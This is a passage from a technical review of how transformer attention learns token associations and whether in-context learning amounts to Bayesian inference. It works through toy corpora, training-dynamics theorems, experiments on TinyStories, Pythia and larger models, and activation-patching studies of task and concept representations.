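where $W$ combines the query and key matrices, $V$ is the value matrix, and the softmax covers only the current and earlier positions. An output matrix $W_O$ turns the final stream into logits. All the weights start at or near zero and train together on the usual next-token loss, at every position of the text.

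Early in training, three statistics of the corpus determine these weights:

- The bigram mapping $\bar B$ records how often one token directly follows another.
- The interchangeability mapping $\bar B^\top \bar B$ records how far two tokens follow the same words, as nouns follow articles. Frequent tokens count for more.
- The context mapping $\bar\Phi$ records how often one token appears anywhere before another.

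The first and third are centred, which means that each entry is compared with what a uniform next-token distribution would give.

A corpus of four sentences is enough to compute them: "in France visit Paris", "in France see Paris", "in Italy visit Rome" and "in Italy tour Rome". It has eight different words and 12 places where the model predicts the next word. The table shows values before centring.

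| Statistic | Pair | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | "visit", then "Paris" | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| Bigram | "visit", then "Rome" | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| Interchangeability | "France" and "Italy" | 4/144 ≈ 0.028 |
| Interchangeability | "Paris" and itself | 2/144 ≈ 0.014 |
| Interchangeability | "Paris" and "Rome" | 1/144 ≈ 0.007 |
| Interchangeability | "Paris" and "France" | 0 |
| Context | "France" before "Paris" | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
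| Context | "visit" before "Paris" | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
| Context | "Italy" before "Paris" | 0 |

The bigram value for "visit" and "Paris" is one occurrence out of 12. Centring subtracts one eighth of the frequency of "visit", 2/12, because there are eight words, and leaves 0.0625. The interchangeability of two words is the sum, over all possible preceding words, of the product of their bigram values. "Paris" and "Rome" share only "visit" as a preceding word, which gives $\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}$. "France" and "Italy" each follow "in" twice, which gives $\tfrac{2}{12}\cdot\tfrac{2}{12}$.

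The context value divides each prediction by the number of words before it. "Paris" is always the fourth word, so each of the three earlier words counts for one third. "France" precedes it in two of the four sentences, and we average over three positions, so the value is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac24 = \tfrac1{18}$.

After "in France visit", the bigram statistic gives "Paris" and "Rome" the same score. The context statistic can break the tie because "France" distinguishes the two cities, while "in" and "visit" come before both equally often.

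### The order in which the weights grow

The theorem in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* describes the weights after $s$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. To leading order,

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top, \qquad W \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q .$$

The binomial coefficients make the value matrix grow roughly as $s^2\eta^2$ and the query-key matrix as $s^4\eta^4$. The matrix $\bar Q$ combines the three statistics. All layers have the same leading terms, so they start out alike and differ only later.

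This order follows from the chain rule. With all weights at zero, only the output matrix has a nonzero gradient, so the model learns only bigrams in the first step. The value matrix starts to change at the second step because its gradient contains the output matrix as a factor. The query-key matrix starts to change at the third because its gradient contains both the output and value matrices. After five steps with a learning rate of 0.005, the three coefficients are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002.

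Attention is therefore almost uniform while the values are being learned. In the toy corpus, uniform attention already breaks the tie between "Paris" and "Rome". The value and output matrices together map "France" to a slightly higher score for "Paris" than for "Rome", by $\tfrac{1}{18}\cdot\tfrac{1}{144}$, omitting common factors that depend on $s$ and $\eta$. This difference depends on the bigram statistic. If "Paris" and "Rome" followed exactly the same words, their columns in the output matrix would be identical, and attention to "France" could not separate them at this stage.

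The construction of $\bar Q$ shows why attention then favours useful tokens. For each prediction in the corpus, it scores every earlier token by how much that token, passed through the value and output matrices, would raise the prediction of the word that actually came next. It subtracts the average score over those tokens, assigns the result to the pair of current and earlier tokens, and averages over the corpus. This is a special case of Agarwal and colleagues' rule, in which attention is uniform and the values have only just begun to form.

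For "in France visit", with "Paris" as the next word, the adjusted scores are 148 for "France", 142 for "visit" and −290 for "in" (in arbitrary units). "In" has a low score because the model mostly associates it with "France" and "Italy" as next words. The query-key matrix adds up the scores from all sentences, and "visit" is the current token in two of them. "In" and "visit" occur in both, while "France" and "Italy" occur in one each. The totals are 148 for "France", 284 for "visit" and −580 for "in", so attention at "visit" will give the most weight to "visit" itself, even though "France" is the most useful token in its own sentence.

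The theorem is narrower than these formulas suggest. It requires a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens, a context of $T \ge 60$ tokens, at most $\sqrt{T}/4$ layers, and

$$s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\, \frac{1}{12L}\right).$$

For three layers, 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, this allows five steps.

The guarantee for the query-key matrix is also weak. The theorem allows an error of up to $13 s^5\eta^5 T$. At these settings, that is at least 290 times the largest possible leading term, so the theorem does not determine even the direction of the matrix. The same is true for any learning rate of at least $1/T$, and the version for random starting weights requires such a rate. The version for weights that start at exactly zero permits much smaller rates, for which the error becomes small relative to the leading term. At the settings of the experiments, the formula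 for attention is better seen as a prediction to test.

### Tests on TinyStories and Pythia

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* first tests the prediction on a three-layer attention-only model. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with the vocabulary limited to the 3,000 most common words. The paper measures agreement by the cosine similarity between each learned matrix and its predicted leading term, which is 1 if the two are proportional.

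Over 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.9995 for the query-key matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. Those 100 epochs amount to about 3,200 steps, far more than the theorem's five. Ten epochs with a different tokenizer and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gave nearly the same agreement.

A run with a learning rate of 0.05 went further into training, and its loss fell from 8.00 (equivalent to uniform guessing among 3,000 words) to 5.35. Similarity was still at least 0.9 for all the matrices after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. The statistics also make intuitive sense. The context mapping connects "fish" with "pond" and "lake", and the bigram mapping connects "red" with "ball" and "truck". However, the matrices weight words by frequency, so high similarity mainly reflects agreement on common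 words.

The paper also removed the leading term from one matrix at a time in the second model and measured the loss again.

| Matrix without its leading term | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key, first to third layer | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, first to third layer | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

Removing the predicted part of the query-key weights raised the loss by at most 0.012, while removing the predicted part of a value matrix raised it by at least 0.84. So although the theory predicts the early attention weights well, those weights barely affect the model's predictions at this stage. The model reduces its loss mostly by averaging the context and mapping the result to an output, much like the hand-built network with uniform attention.

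The paper also tests its theory on a more realistic model, Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout its training. Pythia has MLPs, several heads per layer and embeddings with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in its vocabulary, so its matrices cannot be compared with the predictions entry by entry. Instead, the paper runs each token through the model alone and uses the vectors at every layer to compute a covariance matrix, which measures how similar the tokens are to one another. It compares this matrix with the one the theory predicts from 100,000 samples of web text. For attention, it does the same with the query-key product averaged over the heads in a layer.

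Early in training, the embeddings in all layers and the attention weights in all but the first agreed very strongly with the predicted statistics. The weights later drifted from the prediction, beginning with the earlier layers, but kept much of their resemblance to it for a long time. Heads developed at different rates. Those in layer 2 took longer to resemble the prediction, and those in layer 13 diverged from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24. The embedding results were very similar on a second web corpus.

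The theory has no MLPs, so the paper also makes the Pythia measurement without the MLP output. This changed the results little except in the first layer. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that early MLPs act similarly to the predicted value matrix. The measurement does not test this directly, because the model was still trained with its MLPs.

A more serious limitation is that covariance matrices show which tokens have similar connections, but not what the connections are. Suppose one matrix links "France" to "Paris" and "Italy" to "Rome", and another links "France" to "Rome" and "Italy" to "Paris". If the links are equally strong, both matrices have the same covariance between "France" and "Italy", so comparing covariances could not distinguish the right associations from the wrong ones. Feeding in tokens one at a time also gives the attention heads no context tokens to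 choose between. The results for Pythia are good evidence that corpus statistics shape its representations early on, but much weaker evidence that its heads choose context tokens as the theory describes.

### Why frequent tokens attract attention first

In the toy corpus, attention at "visit" favoured "visit" over "France" because the scores came from two sentences, only one of which contained "France". *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that a one-layer transformer develops a stronger preference for frequent tokens, which training later weakens.

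Chen and colleagues study a network with trainable embeddings, separate query and key matrices and an output projection, but no value matrix or residual stream. In the training data, the next token repeats the current one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn afresh from a fixed distribution π, in which one token is much more common than the rest. Only the current token helps to predict the next one, so good attention would concentrate on the current token. They analyse training from very small random weights, in the limit of infinite data and long contexts, and divide it into four stages.

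1. The embeddings and the output projection grow first, while attention stays close to uniform. All the embeddings point in the same direction, and their lengths are proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The network reaches a point where it predicts the overall frequencies π whatever the current token is.
2. The query and key matrices then grow exponentially. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j$, so every token directs more attention to the most frequent one. This is the focus in the title.
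3. The embeddings of the frequent token and the others begin to change in opposite directions. The rarer tokens' embeddings shrink, and with them their attention to the frequent token. This is the dilution.
4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens make the network unstable in a new direction, and the embeddings start to separate these tokens as well.

Chen and colleagues' gradient formula explains why attention focuses on the most frequent token in the second stage, even though this does not help every token. At the start of that stage, a token would benefit from attending more to the most frequent token only if its own frequency exceeds $\sum_j \pi_j^2$. Their experiments use frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, for which this sum is about 0.60, so only the first token would benefit. But all the embeddings share one direction, so the query and key matrices cannot increase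 the first token's attention to itself without also increasing the other tokens' attention to it. The benefit for the first token outweighs the harm to the others until the embeddings change enough to reduce that harm.

In the experiments with these frequencies, all tokens increased their attention to the most frequent token together between about steps 350 and 550. After that, the most frequent token continued to attend to itself, while the others attended to it less. The same pattern then repeated for the second most frequent token, and so on in order of frequency.

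Chen and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained the same small network on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the WikiText token "continue", attention first spread out, then focused on whitespace, spread out again and settled on "continue" itself. Several embeddings also shrank and then returned to their earlier lengths. Chen and colleagues observed only a few selected tokens. The embeddings of some of the most frequent tokens occasionally shrank too, which the theory does not predict and which they attribute to variation between batches of training text.

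The theorems cover a single cycle, and the one for the fourth stage assumes only three tokens. The cycle repeats in experiments, and Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because, once the network has learned the most frequent token, the remaining tokens form a smaller version of the same problem. The analysis also leaves out multiple heads, multiple layers and layer normalization.

The order of learning nevertheless agrees with the theorem for attention-only models, where the query-key weights are also learned last. In Li and colleagues' experiments on topics, the value matrix also grew before the query and key matrices. In Chen and colleagues' network, having separate query and key matrices delays attention further, because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix and both matrices start close to zero.

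## Whether the model infers a probability over concepts

A network can pick the right output without calculating its probability. A network that works by association uses the context to raise the scores of related outputs, then picks the output with the highest score. In Bayesian inference, the network instead uses the context to update a probability for each possible concept. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability (the posterior) is proportional to the concept's probability before the context (the prior) times the probability of the context given that concept. Either process could produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so a correct answer alone doesn't show which one the network used.

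We can test whether a model infers a probability over concepts by examining its output probabilities. If it does, doubling the amount of independent evidence should double its effect on the log-odds between two answers. A concept that was common in training should need less evidence than a rare one. A single token that is impossible under some concept should rule that concept out, however many other tokens support it. When observations are independent, their order shouldn't matter.

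The boundary between summing associations and inferring a probability over concepts is not sharp, because the log-probabilities of independent clues also add up. A sum of associations therefore amounts to inference if each association has the right size. Training pushes the model in that direction, since the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the posterior. How close a real network gets remains an open question.

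### The exact posterior for latent concept association

In the noise-free version of the task, every target is equally likely beforehand. If the target is $y$, a context token $t$ has probability $e^{-D_H(t,y)/\beta}/Z$, or zero if $t = y$. The sum $Z$ is the same for every target, because every string has the same number of others at each distance. The tokens are independent given the target, so their probabilities multiply. For any $y$ that does not appear in the context $x$, Bayes' rule then gives

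$$\log p(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_H(t_l, y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for all such outputs. An output that does appear in the context has probability zero. Jiang and colleagues use a special case of this formula, a context that repeats one token, in their proof about embedding geometry.

Hamming distance counts disagreements attribute by attribute, so the formula treats each attribute separately. If $n_0$ context tokens have a zero for an attribute and $n_1$ have a one, the log-odds of a zero are $(n_0 - n_1)/\beta$. In the context 001, 010, 100 with β = 1, each attribute has log-odds of 1 for zero, or a probability of 73%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 39% for 000, and ruling out the three context tokens raises this to 69%.

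The hand-built value matrix uses less of the evidence. With orthonormal embeddings and uniform attention, an output's logit equals the share of the context that differs from that output in exactly one attribute. The table compares the two for this context.

| Output | Total distance | Posterior | Logit from the value matrix | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 69% | 1 | 22% |
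| 011, 101, 110 (each) | 5 | 9% | 0.67 | 16% |
| 111 | 6 | 3% | 0 | 8% |
| 001, 010, 100 (each) | 4 | 0% | 0 | 8% |

Both methods rank 000 first, but the network gives 24% to three outputs that are impossible.

The posterior and the value matrix can also favour different answers. With six attributes and the context 110000, 001100, 000011, each attribute is 0 in two tokens and 1 in the other, so 000000 has the highest posterior. None of the three tokens is its neighbour, so the value matrix gives it a logit of zero, while 18 other outputs get ⅓. In the three-attribute task, the context 000, 001, 011, 101 contains all three neighbours of 001, so the value matrix ranks 001 first, although its presence in the context rules it out. Such conflicts become rare in long contexts.

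### Averaging discards the amount of evidence

The posterior depends on a sum over the context, but attention computes an average. If we repeat a whole context ten times, the last token, which supplies the query, is unchanged, and softmax divides each token's weight among its ten copies. The gathered vector and the output probabilities therefore stay the same. This holds for any query-key weights in Jiang and colleagues' network, which has no information about positions. But the posterior log-odds become ten times as large. For the context 001, 010, 100, the odds of 000 over 011 rise from about 7:1 to about 485 million:1, while the hand-built network still gives 000 a probability of 22%.

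With a larger vocabulary, this network is even less confident. Its logits always lie between 0 and 1, so with 256 tokens it can never assign any output a probability above about 1%. This doesn't reduce accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest, but the probabilities are nothing like a posterior.

The missing factor is $L/\beta$. If every context has the same length, training can build this factor into the weights, for instance by making the value matrix larger. But if the network's logits are right for 64 tokens, they would be far too small at 256, where the posterior log-odds are about four times as large on average.

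A full transformer has other ways to supply the scale. If a head attends evenly to all $L$ positions, a fixed first token gets a weight of $1/L$, and an MLP could use this information about the length to rescale the logits. Experiments would be needed to show whether a trained model does anything like this.

### Prompts as evidence about a hidden concept

The best-known Bayesian account of in-context learning describes only what an ideal predictor would do, not these mechanics. Xie and colleagues derive it from five premises.

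1. A concept θ, drawn from a prior, sets the transition probabilities of each training document's hidden Markov model.
2. The language model has learned the resulting distribution over documents exactly.
3. A prompt consists of $n$ independent examples of $k$ tokens each, followed by a test input. All of them come from one concept, θ*, and a delimiter such as a new line separates them. The last token of each example is its answer.
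4. The concept θ* occurs in the training distribution, and every move between hidden states is possible under it. Otherwise a prompt could have probability zero.
5. The delimiter doesn't strongly favour a wrong concept, and examples begin roughly as text does after a delimiter.

The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta .$$

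The evidence from $n$ examples multiplies the weight of a rival concept $\theta$, relative to that of the correct concept $\theta^*$, by $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n(\theta)$ tends to a negative number for every rival, the correct concept eventually dominates the weighted average over concepts.

Inferring the concept is difficult because prompts do not look like training text. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, but the prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". This jump is improbable under the biography concept and might be less so under another. Suppose each example is ten times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, but the jump after it is three times less likely. Five examples then favour the right concept by about 400 to 1. If the jump were twenty times less likely, they would favour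 the rival by 32 to 1, and further examples would increase those odds.

Xie and colleagues' distinguishability condition keeps this from happening:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}} \quad \text{for every } \theta \neq \theta^* .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the left is the average log-likelihood advantage of the correct concept at the $j$th token of an example. The terms on the right bound the error from unnatural starts and delimiters. Under this condition, the model's most probable output converges to the correct one as $n$ grows. The theorem does not cover how much probability the model gives that output.

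Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because every input token, not only the answer, provides evidence. When some other concepts are too similar to the correct one to rule out, two further theorems bound the extra error, which shrinks roughly as $1/k$. Concepts that are hard to tell apart also tend to predict similar outputs.

The condition is strict. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{start}}$ equals $\ln(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of every possible starting state. With 100 hidden states, $c$ is at most 1/100, so even with a neutral delimiter, each example must favour the right concept by an average factor of more than 100. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker evidence may be enough in practice.

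### Where the theory fits and where it strains

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset of about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. Networks trained on a single concept, or on documents with random transitions, did not learn in context, which supports the claim that a mixture of concepts in training matters. In-context learning also failed for concepts outside the original five, as premise 4 would suggest. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a model could perform a task unlike any in its training text.

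Premise 2 is harder to defend. A model can fit ordinary documents well and still assign poor probabilities to prompts, because prompts are rare in training and contribute little to the loss. The GINC results below show such a gap for a vocabulary of 50 and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
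| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time without attention, fits the documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but does much better at in-context learning. So how well a network fits the training distribution does not determine how well it infers the concept. Attention, which is not part of the theory, is also not necessary for this kind of inference.

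Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This is evidence against the claim that the model infers a probability over concepts, but does not disprove it. In a hidden Markov model, each example affects the probability of the next, so even exact inference can depend somewhat on order.

Later work relaxes some of the premises. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis that bounds the error by $\log(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of length $\tau$. The logarithm arises because a Bayesian predictor that gives each of $N$ concepts a prior of $1/N$ has a total loss over the text at most $\ln N$ higher than that of a predictor that knows the concept, however long the text is.

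### Tasks with a known posterior

Nobody can calculate the true posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, use artificial tasks with a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. They call these tasks Bayesian wind tunnels. They train small networks on each task and compare the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty in bits, with that of the exact posterior.

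In the bijection task, a random one-to-one mapping links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so after $k-1$ pairs the correct entropy is $\log_2(21-k)$ bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average.

In the second task, the network predicts the next symbol in a sequence generated by a hidden Markov model with five hidden states, and each sequence comes from a new model. A tuned transformer had an average error of 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training. At 50 steps the error was 0.029 bits, still small. A variant without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 steps (0.0016 bits) but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50, so attention in those layers mattered mainly for longer sequences.

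In a third task, associative recall, the network must find a cue's partner among pairs in the prompt. The next table compares architectures, including Mamba, a recurrent design whose updates depend on the input.

| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
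| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference has three components: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about a changing state, and retrieving stored items by content. They say only the transformer has all three. But in the hidden Markov comparison, the transformer's error is about 650 times that of the tuned transformer, which is almost the same size. Training choices can evidently change these errors a great deal, so the ranking of architectures is less certain than the finding that a transformer can come close to the posterior.

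The tasks also require less than their descriptions suggest. The bijection task has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, but a network only needs to track which outputs have appeared to get the right probabilities for a new input. In the hidden Markov task, a header at the start of each sequence encodes the transition and emission probabilities, so the network tracks a hidden state within a known process. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model has to infer the transition probabilities.

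A fourth task comes closer to inferring a concept from examples. The network sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three unknown weights and predicts the output for a new point. The transformer's predictions differed from the exact answer by a KL divergence of 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for an MLP. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Entropy alone can't establish that two distributions match, so Agarwal and colleagues also compare the distributions directly. For the hidden Markov task, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance, another measure of mismatch, of 0.018. These figures can't both be right, because a KL divergence that small limits the total variation distance to about 0.007. Either figure alone would still indicate a close match.

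### The geometry of keys and values

Agarwal and colleagues describe the computation inside these transformers in three stages. The first layer gives the possible inputs nearly orthogonal keys, so that queries can address each one separately. In the middle layers, queries increasingly align with the keys that remain relevant. The last layers represent how uncertain the answer is. Between training steps 100,000 and 150,000 in the bijection task, the attention outputs came to lie along a curve ordered by posterior entropy. Attention patterns barely changed during that time, while predictions improved most where few answers remained. This agrees with the claim in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* that attention stabilizes before the values do.

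The evidence that the keys are unusually orthogonal is weaker. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052 in the bijection model, which Agarwal and colleagues compare with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the standard formula, $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, gives only 0.058, so the keys are barely more orthogonal than random vectors. The ablations are more informative. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other.

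### The same geometry in large language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for these patterns in pretrained models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the last layer, the value vectors varied mostly along a few directions, and in several models their position along the main direction correlated with the entropy of the next-token prediction. In Llama-3.2-1B, restricting the prompts to mathematics raised the top two directions' share of the variation from 51% to 74%. The restriction made little difference in Phi-2 and Pythia-410M.

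Attention also became more selective with depth, though the amount varied by architecture. Its entropy fell by 82% to 86% from the first layer to the last in Pythia-410M and Phi-2, by 31% in Llama-3.2-1B, and by only 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. In an earlier DeepSeek model with standard attention, entropy fell by 51%, which suggests that the compression is a likely cause of the smaller drop.

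To test whether models update on evidence in a prompt, Agarwal and colleagues gave them up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and then a new word. They calculated a posterior for θ, the probability that a word is positive, from a uniform prior and labels with 10% noise. The table shows the absolute correlation between the main value direction and the Bayesian entropy.

| Model | Average entropy error (bits) | Correlation |
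|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The correlations show that four of the models have an internal direction that changes with the evidence. The entropy errors are much less impressive. The paper defines the Bayesian entropy as the entropy of θ, which is not directly comparable with a model's uncertainty about its next token. If the entropy of the next label is used instead, the correct value always lies between 0.70 and 1 bit. A model that always gave both labels equal probability would then be off by at most 0.30 bits, which is less than the error of four of the five models.

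One of the controls is also evidence against the stated posterior. Shuffling the labels within a prompt removed the steady movement along the value direction, even though the formula uses only the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change. Agarwal and colleagues take the result as confirmation, on the grounds that shuffled labels carry no evidence. The models were apparently responding to which word had which label, which is sensible because a new word's meaning is relevant to its label, but the formula doesn't describe that inference.

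The clearest result comes from interventions on Pythia-410M, in which Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with entropy from the value vectors at five layers at once. The correlation between that direction and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, yet the match with the Bayesian answer changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions instead slightly improved the match. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty rather than the place where the model computes it. The information could also be spread over many directions. Since Pythia-410M matched the Bayesian answer poorly to begin with, the intervention had little Bayesian behaviour to disrupt.

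### Tests of Bayesian consistency

It is possible to test for Bayesian behaviour without looking inside a model or knowing its prior. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 30 of 50 flips. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior predicts heads next with probability 31/52, or about 60%. If we let this Bayesian imagine the next 25 flips and then make a new prediction, the answer will vary from one imagined sequence to another, but its average must still be 31/52, because imagined flips contain no new information about the coin. This is the martingale property:

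$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 1 .$$

The martingale property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains a partial converse, which is that predictions with this property imply a latent variable θ with a generalised posterior, even if nobody specified one.

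*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the property by having models continue random sequences and comparing the results with confidence intervals from a Bayesian reference model. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a plain-language version about patients with a symptom and a disease.

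Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, which is in doubt because attention takes averages. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate but did not match it exactly.

Small errors can explain some of the failures on long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it makes at least one in 22% of 25-step sequences and in 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues restrict many of their tests to short sequences for this reason, so the failures with normal data are more serious.

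Passing the test is weak evidence of inference, because an attention head that predicts heads at the average rate of past flips would also pass. After 30 heads in 50 flips, it predicts 60%. If the next flip is sampled from that prediction, its prediction after the flip is still 60% on average. Failing the test is therefore evidence against even this simple form of averaging.

Falck and colleagues' results rule out the simplest Bayesian reading of in-context learning, in which the model identifies the observations as independent draws and infers their distribution. They say that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That claim is too broad, because the martingale property follows only for a learner that treats the observations as exchangeable. A model trained on web text might reasonably assign some probability to a list of numbers changing its pattern or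 ending, and Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov documents are not exchangeable either.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to models' reasoning by measuring whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief later changes. A Bayesian's initial belief should not predict this, because it would already account for any predictable change. If a model that starts at 70% tends to end up higher and one that starts at 30% tends to end up lower, the reasoning is entrenching the initial belief instead of testing it.

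*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes measuring how large such violations are, not just whether they occur. A model that violates exchangeability cannot exactly match a Bayesian posterior, but its total prediction loss can still be close to the Bayesian optimum. For example, if its predictions differ from the Bayesian ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per observation, its expected extra loss over 100 observations drawn from the Bayesian model is 1 nat.

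## Attention heads that carry concepts in large language models

Output probabilities can show whether a model behaves as though it had inferred a hidden concept, but not which parts of the model carry it. Researchers have looked for those parts by intervening on attention heads, studying first stored facts and later whole tasks.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Before attention drew on the subject, early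 MLPs had added many related words to the subject's residual stream. In about 70% of predictions, attention then extracted the right attribute, often through heads whose weights mapped the subject to that attribute. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied tasks that a prompt demonstrates through examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then inserted this activation, the task vector, while the model processed "Corn →" without the examples. Across 18 tasks, models kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt,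 compared with 10% to 20% without the vector. The vector could also override a prompt. When the examples demonstrated picking the last item of a list but the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced representations of tasks to a small number of attention heads. These function vectors made the model perform the task even without examples and in ordinary prose, and adding two of them sometimes produced a combined task. They often contained information about the possible outputs, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, which is what attention would produce by averaging.

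### A country that the prompt never names

A task vector stays the same throughout a prompt, but the unnamed country in "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," changes with each example. A model could have learned a direct link from Oshawa to Ottawa, or it could work out Canada first and then Canada's capital. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* investigates which it does.

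The main experiments use Google's Gemma-2-27B and puzzles about more than 40 countries. The inputs are cities, universities or landmarks, and the outputs are capitals or telephone codes. Given 20 examples, the model solves most of these puzzles. The paper then patches activations between prompts that differ in the type of input or output as well as in the country:

1. Run the model on "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," where the answer is 1, Canada's telephone code. Save the outputs of a few heads at the last position.
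2. Run it on "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," where the answer is Rome, and overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Compare the logits of Rome and Ottawa.

Ottawa combines the country from the first prompt with the output type of the second, so the paper calls it the type-corrected answer. It is not the answer to either prompt. A change towards Ottawa rules out the simplest explanation, that the heads carry a finished answer, but leaves several others possible.

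| What the heads might carry | Answer expected after patching |
|---|---|
| The finished answer, "1" | 1 |
| The city, Oshawa | Ottawa, if later layers can still work out the country |
| The country, Canada | Ottawa |
| Several facts about Canada, including its capital | Ottawa |

The paper measures the effect by how much of the original logit difference disappears. If Rome's logit is 8 higher than Ottawa's before patching and 2 higher afterwards, the score is 75%. A score above 100% means Ottawa's logit is now higher than Rome's. Because a patch could raise this score just by lowering Rome's logit, the paper also tracks the rank of the type-corrected answer in the whole vocabulary.

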